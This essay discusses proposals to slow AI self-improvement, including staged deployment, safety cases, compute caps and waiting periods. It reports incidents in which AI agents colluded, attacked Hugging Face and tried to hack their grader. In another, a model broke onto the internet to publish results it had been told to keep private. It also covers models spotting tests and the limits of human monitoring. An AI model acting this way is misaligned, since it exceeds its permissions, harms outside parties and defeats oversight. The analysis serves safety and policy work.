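# Staged deployment and compute limits as ways to slow AI self-improvement

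## How AI helps to build AI, and where the process can be slowed

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. Today the process is partial. People choose the research questions and make the large decisions, and AI speeds up much of the work in between. In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement. In 2026, a number of researchers and company heads began to argue that companies should deliberately slow this process, for example by delaying some uses of new models or by capping the computing work ("compute") used to make models more capable.

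People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean two different things, which causes some confusion about whether it has begun. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry. He meant AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which is a matter of degree. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its successor without any human intervention. Nobody has disclosed such a system.

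### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Engineers begin with pre-training, in which they have a neural network predict the next word across a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers after each batch to improve its predictions. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug in a program. A grader, which can be a test program, another model or a person, scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes whatever led to high scores more likely.

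Researchers also run a much larger number of experiments around these two stages. A full training run costs too much to risk on an untested idea, so they test changes on small models, keep the few that help, and combine them for the next big run. On most days, researchers think of a change, write the code for it, run it on chips and interpret the result. When the big run ends, the company tests the model and usually has its own staff use it (internal deployment) before releasing it to customers or the public (external deployment), if it releases it at all.

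AI now does part of the work at most of these points. Models write and debug research code, generate training data, grade other models' attempts and run experiments. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy institute RAND, notes that several frontier companies report that AI generates most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

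As a chain, the loop runs from model to research output to next model:

1. A company finishes a model and gives it to its own researchers.
2. The model, running on some of the company's chips, produces code, data, experiment designs and analyses.
3. Researchers, with the model's help, run experiments on more of the chips and find out which ideas work.
4. The company spends compute and data on a training run that puts the working ideas into a new model.
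5. The new model takes the old one's place in step 1 and does the same work faster or better.

External deployment contributes to the process indirectly, because customers' payments buy more chips. But AI can also help build AI without any public release. According to The Indian Express, the gains at Anthropic came from unreleased internal models. Three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. A rule that applies only from public release would have taken effect too late to cover the research work of all three.

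### How fast the loop runs now

Anthropic has published two measures of how much of its work AI does. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the September figure. Neither figure measures the speed of progress. AI-written code can be wordier than a person's, and some of it is code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

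How much AI speeds up improvement in the models themselves is harder to establish, and Anthropic's estimates have changed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. In late September, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave about 1.7 times.

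The most detailed outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data (benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and staff surveys) and interviewed about 15 employees.

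Their main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts a model's results on many benchmarks on a single scale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes their finding that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku document because METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

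Alongside this calculation, METR gave a looser judgement based partly on evidence it could not publish. Most staff on the project think Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Such a wide range seems warranted. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

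The index itself may also be misleading. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's caveat that the gain may hold only for tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not for "messy" work that is hard to define. Growth in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may also have been unusually slow, which would make later gains look larger. But METR thinks it could be underestimating the acceleration if automating further research tasks speeds things up again, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

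METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, and thinks that other causes mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, a rough estimate is that removing AI from its research altogether would slow it to about 1.2 times the old pace. Slowing it further would require limits on something else, such as chips.

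Staff estimates are far higher. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because one person's speedup is not the same as the company's. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster, for example, may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

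METR also looked for anything that would stop the acceleration within 12 months: a shortage of ideas for better algorithms, of compute for training or experiments, or of data. It saw no evidence of a significant obstacle. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it does not claim to be confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

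The redactions go well beyond that one topic. METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis. His defence is reasonable in itself, but the public is left with a number and very little of the reasoning behind it.

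METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it concluded that the public August report "overall understates" what was going on. Any rule that takes effect at a set speed-up would be hard to apply, because present measurements cannot distinguish "not yet 2" from "about 2" and the data are held by the company that would have to stop.

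A naive extrapolation from these findings, thezvi writes, puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes that AI will move from helping researchers to working independently as quickly as the extrapolation predicts. Anthropic's staff described mostly assistance when they spoke to METR, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, offers the most detailed dissent. Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their staff's real work, and finds that AI completes far shorter tasks there than the well-known forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than those forecasts predicted. He argues that this is because benchmarks consist of tasks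 a machine can mark as passed or failed, while real research mostly does not. He uses little or no Anthropic data because he thinks the company has released none of comparable quality.

Both findings could be true, because METR measured well-specified tasks at one company and Naam looked at untidy work at two others. The disagreement is about how far gains on gradable tasks carry over into research in practice, and better tests may not settle that soon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later METR study of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) judge that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

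Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by frontier companies, leading hardware vendors, or anyone else in the industry on what share of research AI performs, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how far improvements trace back to AI-generated ideas. METR was able to produce its figures because Anthropic invited it in.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They appeared to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Amodei stresses that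 they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the grader.

The incident did little damage. It was a failure of containment, the technical limits on what a model can reach or change, and did not involve self-improvement. Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same disposition, which he thinks could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic. Containment also matters for self-improvement inside AI companies. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems doing research there have insider access to the most sensitive code, data and models, so someone who compromised one of them could subtly influence later systems.

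Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He gave the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and the other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing part in building AI. He called for "pacing the frontier", a phrase that is also the name of an open letter to which the essay links. By pacing he means setting the rate of progress so that companies have time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators have time to confirm it. Training and technical progress would go on. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

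1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
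3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with it. METR's assessment was already under way at Anthropic by then. McCandlish describes the assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators but uses it to illustrate why they are a good idea.

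### The argument for slowing, and what each limit acts on

The case for slowing the loop, in Amodei's essay and in most proposals since, comes down to four premises:

1. The loop may make models more capable faster than people learn to understand and control them.
2. The loop has inputs and links that somebody can restrict.
3. Restricting them yields time.
4. The time lowers the danger.

The claim that the loop may outrun safety work depends on the speed of both capabilities and safety research, and METR's figures cover only capabilities. Safety researchers use the same models, and if AI doubled their pace as well, the gap between the two kinds of work would widen less than one would expect from METR's figures alone. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for safety research.

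The easiest of the four claims to accept is that somebody can restrict the loop, because training runs and experiments need large numbers of chips, and a company decides which models its staff may use for what. It is less clear whether an outsider could tell that the company had kept to such a decision, given how little the companies report.

Suppose a worrying level of capability is two years away at the old pace. At twice that pace, it would arrive in one year. Without AI's help, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, and it would arrive in about 20 months. By this crude estimate, removing AI's help from research would gain roughly eight months, if METR's central guesses hold and the pace stays constant. It would gain more if the loop is about to speed up further, less if AI accounts for under 80% of the speed-up, and almost nothing if a competitor a few months behind carried on as before.

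Amodei thinks today's models give researchers a great deal to study, and that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He concedes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed it. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later ones. The extra time he describes is longer than the eight months above, and its benefit depends on how companies use it.

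The mechanisms act at different points in the chain. Staged deployment limits what people may do with a finished model, and widens its use step by step as evidence shows that each step is safe enough. A waiting period bars a new model from capabilities research for a fixed time after training, which delays its use in developing the next model. A compute allocation cap limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to capabilities research, so the company can run fewer experiments and its training runs are smaller, however good its ideas are. A training compute threshold applies only to the training run. Above a certain number of operations, the developer must report the run, accept restrictions or not start it. Steering AI towards narrow public-interest uses changes what customers pay for, and therefore the revenue available to buy more chips. Agreements between companies and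 between states determine whether competitors develop AI under the same limits.

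## Staged deployment matched to the capacity to check and contain

A company that deploys a model in stages might run it first in a sealed test environment, then among its own staff, then with a few hundred vetted customers and finally with the public. The company moves to the next stage only when the evidence supports it, and can keep the model at its current stage or move it back at any point.

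Unlike a pause, staged deployment lets work continue at the current step while evidence accumulates, although a company that cannot produce the evidence may end up pausing. It also differs from a one-off release test, which comes only at the end of development, when staff may already have used the model for months. A compute limit caps the amount of research whether or not anyone has found a danger, while staged deployment sets no cap as long as the company keeps producing the evidence.

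### From GPT-2 to if-then policies

OpenAI tried a staged release with GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. In February it published a small version and withheld the full one, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not have recalled any version after releasing it, since anyone could keep a copy.

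From 2023, companies wrote if-then policies, which require a company to have certain safeguards before it goes further with a model that reaches a certain capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The framework applies these levels to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

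*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR count of twelve company policies, of which nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The conditions vary considerably. A model could reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks, which depends on what the model can do, and still fall below Google DeepMind's threshold, which depends on how much harm the model would add. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It had put off defining one, then dropped the category in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026.

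Version 3.0 also removed Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The policy therefore no longer requires Anthropic to pause in a close race, when the temptation to skip safeguards would be greatest.

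Anterola and colleagues also give a simple way to calculate what a narrower release achieves. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, and subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They then multiply the AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers, less than 1 if only vetted customers can, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download it and strip out the safeguards. If a model would add $10 billion of harm a year at a factor of 1, for example, a release to vetted customers with a factor of 0.1 would bring that down to $1 billion. (These numbers are only illustrative, and the paper's own factors are the researchers' guesses.)

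The calculation suits misuse, where the danger grows with the number of users, but not a model that misbehaves by itself, where the danger depends more on what the model can access. A few hundred researchers might give a model access to a company's source code and chips, while millions of customers use it only in a chat window.

### OpenAI's three stages

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published a scheme that covers training and internal use as well as release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Four layers of protection run through all three:

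- alignment, which means training the model to behave as its developers intend;
- security and sandboxing, which restrict the files, tools and networks it can reach;
- blocking safeguards, such as classifiers that judge requests and actions and stop the dangerous ones;
- monitoring and response.

In the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm. A sandbox limits the model's privileges, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and a network barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to break out. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the scheme, gives three reasons for the strictness. The models have not yet been through safety training and review, researchers sometimes run them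 at unusual scale (OpenAI put 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes mathematics problem), and training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

OpenAI can also stop a research job centrally, as *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains. Each job has an identification number, and the system that runs the model uses a service called Control Room to check that the job still has permission to continue. If someone withdraws permission, the model's output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, no job gets permission. OpenAI did not want the off switch to depend on researchers' own code, because they change it constantly.

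On 20 September, an agent in a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a fault in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order, so a faster switch would have saved little time without an earlier decision to stop the job.

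Internal deployment takes the model out of the sandbox. Employees use it for everyday work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. Safety now depends mostly on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. Before deploying the model internally, OpenAI tests its alignment and its "monitorability", meaning how reliably a monitor can spot bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat, for example, is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. Some of the tests look for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of past programming work to see what the new model tends to do.

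These tests concern behaviour, so a model that behaved perfectly would pass them even if it tripled the pace of OpenAI's research. The Preparedness Framework does track self-improvement, but it requires only more safeguards in response, and these do not necessarily slow progress. The scheme therefore slows recursive self-improvement mainly when a model fails a test or when gathering the evidence takes time.

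External deployment brings in users who may try to make the model do harm. OpenAI runs more safety tests, uses automated attacks to test the model's defences, and reviews the alerts from internal use. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. After release, it looks for misuse across many accounts and restricts some cyber and biological capabilities to vetted specialists.

The reviews are internal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right to approve the company's actions, including the power to halt a release.

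### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

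卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The training team sets out its evidence on alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
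4. During the run, the job pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.
5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI activates a plan to pause every run that relies on it.

The individual vetoes make a run easier to stop than to start, which seems right. But everyone who holds one works for OpenAI and shares its interest in finishing the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI has since gone somewhat further. By November, according to Raj, every research job in which a model acts as an agent, including evaluations and data processing, needed a link to an approved safety case.

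### The pauses and delays of 2026

The best evidence on whether gates like these hold is what companies did when a model failed.

In July, OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model that its staff had been using on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case, described in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, OpenAI told the model to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. An OpenAI employee known as roon wrote that the company had taken down a popular system "at expense to internal acceleration", so the withdrawal slowed research at least a little. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, warns that this approach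 works only if developers use the failures to find the underlying problem. If they just patch each failure as it appears, he thinks they are sitting on "a time bomb".

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 7 August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra, its next flagship, until the work met stricter security controls. It did so because tests had suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, reports that the large run started on 28 August and that Astra began to reach customers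 on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first stop.

The DNS incident led to another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in both training and evaluation of the most capable models. At about the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a finished model being withheld because of safety test results. OpenAI has since published safety results for GPT-6.2, so the decision held back one model rather than the whole line.

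Anthropic delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, a six-week delay now holds back at most as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have before, because researchers can keep improving the training recipe while they wait. Anthropic also postponed internal deployment, which affects self-improvement more directly because it delays when a new model starts helping with research.

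All of these were voluntary. OpenAI complains that it lost ground to competitors because of its pause, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

### How checking capacity sets a ceiling

Each stage of deployment should be no larger than what people can check. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this limits the number of agents.

Suppose a company has 20 reviewers who can each properly examine 50 flagged actions a day, or 1,000 in all, and each agent sets off two flags a day. The reviewers can then keep up with at most 1,000 ÷ 2 = 500 agents. If the company runs 1,000 agents, half of the flags go unread and the backlog grows by 1,000 a day. To run 10,000 agents, as OpenAI did for its mathematics problem, it would need 400 reviewers.

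The company could also make its classifier less sensitive. At one flag per agent, the ceiling doubles to 1,000 agents, but the classifier will miss some real problems. Or the company could have AI review most of the flags. Infosecurity Magazine describes automated investigators at OpenAI that look into suspicious activity. If such a system correctly dismissed 95% of flags, the original 20 reviewers could cover all 10,000 agents. The ceiling would then depend almost entirely on how good the automated reviewer is, and a reviewer built from a similar model might miss the same things.

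Averages also understate the worst case, because agents can misbehave together. About 700 agents joined the attack in July. If that many agents each set off ten flags in an hour, the 20 reviewers would need a week to check them all. A cautious company would therefore run well below the ceiling, or stop everything once the review queue passed a certain length.

### Gates on what people still understand

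Someone can read every flagged action and still not understand the research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a gate that tests for that understanding. Independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to the training recipe, and study it. They then question the people responsible, who must explain it without AI's help, much as in a thesis defence.

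The team as a whole must thoroughly know the design, the code's behaviour and the process, and have a good grasp of the findings. It doesn't have to explain why the model itself behaves as it does, beyond what the industry generally understands. If the team doesn't meet this standard, it must stop developing that piece of work and any release that depends on it until it has filled the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Teams can appeal.

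The proposal responds to a change in how researchers work. When Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" research, it means a person supervises, corrects and approves the output, all of which can be done without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects and found more code and fewer human review comments per line. Accounts that run many agents had far fewer still. Comments are a rough measure, since better code may need fewer of them.

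An audit of this kind would hold research to the pace at which people can learn what their AI systems have done. In full recursive self-improvement nobody could explain the work, so the audit would block it without anyone having to measure the model's capability. The weak point is that staff could have the model coach them before the audit, and learn a change well enough to explain it but not to notice a subtle fault.

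### Gates on capability and on risk

Other proposals would have the state decide whether a model can go ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. As part of the pacing, regulators would block a model above a capability threshold if its developer had not made matching gains in safety. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

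Hours after Amodei presented his proposals, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar one. InfoCom reports that they want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each set capability limit. For the first limit, companies would mainly have to prove that people can still monitor the models, which OpenAI has found harder as capability rises. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits.

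Both plans need a measure of capability. OpenAI prefers perplexity, together with other evaluations. To compute it, one gives the model a text and records the probability p that it assigned to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Within one company, the measure is easy to compute and hard to dispute. It is much less useful for comparing models from different companies, because the result depends on the test text and on how each model splits text into pieces. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the values are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. That omission is serious because much recent progress came from such reasoning. "Matching gains in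 safety" would be even harder to measure, because no comparable index exists for safety.

Anterola and colleagues would base the trigger for automated AI research on the rate of progress instead of its level. An assessor would measure progress, estimate the earlier trend and check whether a new model breaks it. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that the margin of error would be wide. A researcher in a survey cited by Bodkin and colleagues raised the more basic problem that red lines match the danger people care about less closely as they become more concrete.

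AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes limiting the risk of catastrophe directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate that risk at each company over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require each company's risk to stay below a maximum, for example a 1% existential risk per month.

The forecasting group derives the 1% from the takeoff period, the time between AI that automates software engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts in nearly all fields. It assumes this period would last 1.5 years at full speed and carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, which the gate could lower to about 40%. Three frontier companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. At a 1% risk per company-month, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.99^54, or 58%, which leaves a risk of 42%. The 75%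 risk at full speed equals about 2.5% per company-month.

Under a monthly limit, risk adds up over time. If the gate stretched the same takeoff to three years and every company stayed exactly at 1% a month, the total risk would be 66%. To keep it at 40%, the limit would have to fall to about 0.5%. A regulator would need to cap the total risk, or tighten the monthly limit as the period grew longer. AI Futures Project concedes that even 1% is "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

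In return, companies would gain from anything that lowers the risk, including methods that don't slow them down. They might choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or withdraw a model caught trying to shape its successor. Compared with a fixed limit on research compute, the group also expects the delay to come later in the takeoff, when extra time is more useful because the AI systems can help with safety work.

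Nobody could check the estimates against experience, though. If all three companies got through 18 months without a catastrophe, that would be unsurprising whether the monthly risk was 1% or 0.1%.

### Internal use and freed compute

Gates on public release don't cover models that a company keeps for itself, and both of the July incidents involved such models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer, compares the incidents to an aeroplane crashing on bystanders during a test flight. An internal model could also do damage quietly, by fudging experimental results or misdirecting researchers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also warns that risks now emerge during development.

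A release gate could speed up research. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, with 60,000 serving customers and 40,000 doing research. If holding back a model leaves 10,000 of the customer-serving chips idle and the company gives them to its researchers, the researchers have 25% more compute than before. The lost revenue would later leave the company with less money to buy chips. To prevent this shift of compute to research, AI Futures Project would require companies to use a minimum share of their compute to serve customers.

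OpenAI's scheme answers part of the objection, because it has gates at training and internal deployment as well as at release. But OpenAI can change its own policy, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Neither law has a mechanism to check that a company follows its own plan.

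### Models that recognise tests

Any deployment gate that depends on test results is weaker if models can tell when they are being tested, because a model might behave well in the test and badly afterwards. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* confirms that models are getting better at spotting signs of a test, such as made-up data or an obstacle that seems deliberate. A test that looked realistic to one generation of models may therefore look artificial to the next.

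In OpenAI's own study of the problem, the models that thought most about what a test was for heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what one would fear. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests could still rank models even though the scores were inaccurate. This is somewhat reassuring for now, but the result comes from the company's own models and is little evidence about a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

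In response, OpenAI relies on more than tests. It monitors models during training and internal work, has them continue real past conversations, and uses AI auditors to try to provoke bad behaviour. It has also proposed that developers track how often a model recognises tests and block any model that exceeds a set rate. These measures help, but monitors can also miss problems, and models can recognise simulated tools. The most realistic evidence comes from internal use, so a company must decide whether to allow that use before it has the evidence. In July, a model passed OpenAI's tests, and its failures were discovered only when staff used it.

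### Who does the checking

The people who decide whether a deployment goes ahead may be incompetent or too close to the company. Hyperdimensional doubted in February 2026 that officials could design standards for frontier AI that improved on what companies already do, and said officials would probably make things worse. It proposed private auditors under public oversight instead, as in finance, where audit fees average less than 0.1% of a listed company's revenue.

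Auditors need something definite to check. thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports, but doubts that anyone could write requirements for these reports that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping a separate policy of its own.

The other difficulty is how much access outside assessors get. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers. These are the right things to examine, but critics think the agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public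 Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out Apollo's terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Those terms let readers see where the gaps are. They would not be enough for an assessor who had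 to put a number on a company's risk and defend it to a government.

AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors hard to call their models safe, and finds it hard to design an institution that could withstand the pressure. It also worries that government officials could use risk estimates to punish a company they disliked, because the estimates involve so much judgement. This would be harder under a compute limit that applied equally to every frontier company.

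## Waiting periods before a new model may help build the next

A waiting period keeps a new model out of capabilities research for a fixed time after training. Applying one takes much less judgement than estimating risk, because compliance depends mainly on dates. It also holds back models that speed up research but behave well enough to pass safety tests.

A waiting period delays when researchers can start using a finished model to build the next one. In the meantime, they keep their older models and all their chips, and the company may sell the new model to customers if it is safe to release. How much the wait slows research therefore depends on how much better the new model is than the older ones.

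*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), by the research group Forethought, suggested an earlier kind of speed limit. A company would work out how fast it could advance while its safety procedures kept up, and would commit to going no faster unless this meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Forethought argued that when progress is fast, a company has to repeat its tests more often, and employees who see it breaking its own rules may not have time to speak up. Forethought also wanted companies without strong protections to pause once AI had doubled the pace of software progress compared with 2020 to 2023. METR's estimate for Anthropic is also about a doubling, though compared with a later period. Forethought's limit applies to the overall rate of progress, which is hard to measure, whereas a regulator could enforce a waiting period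 without knowing that rate.

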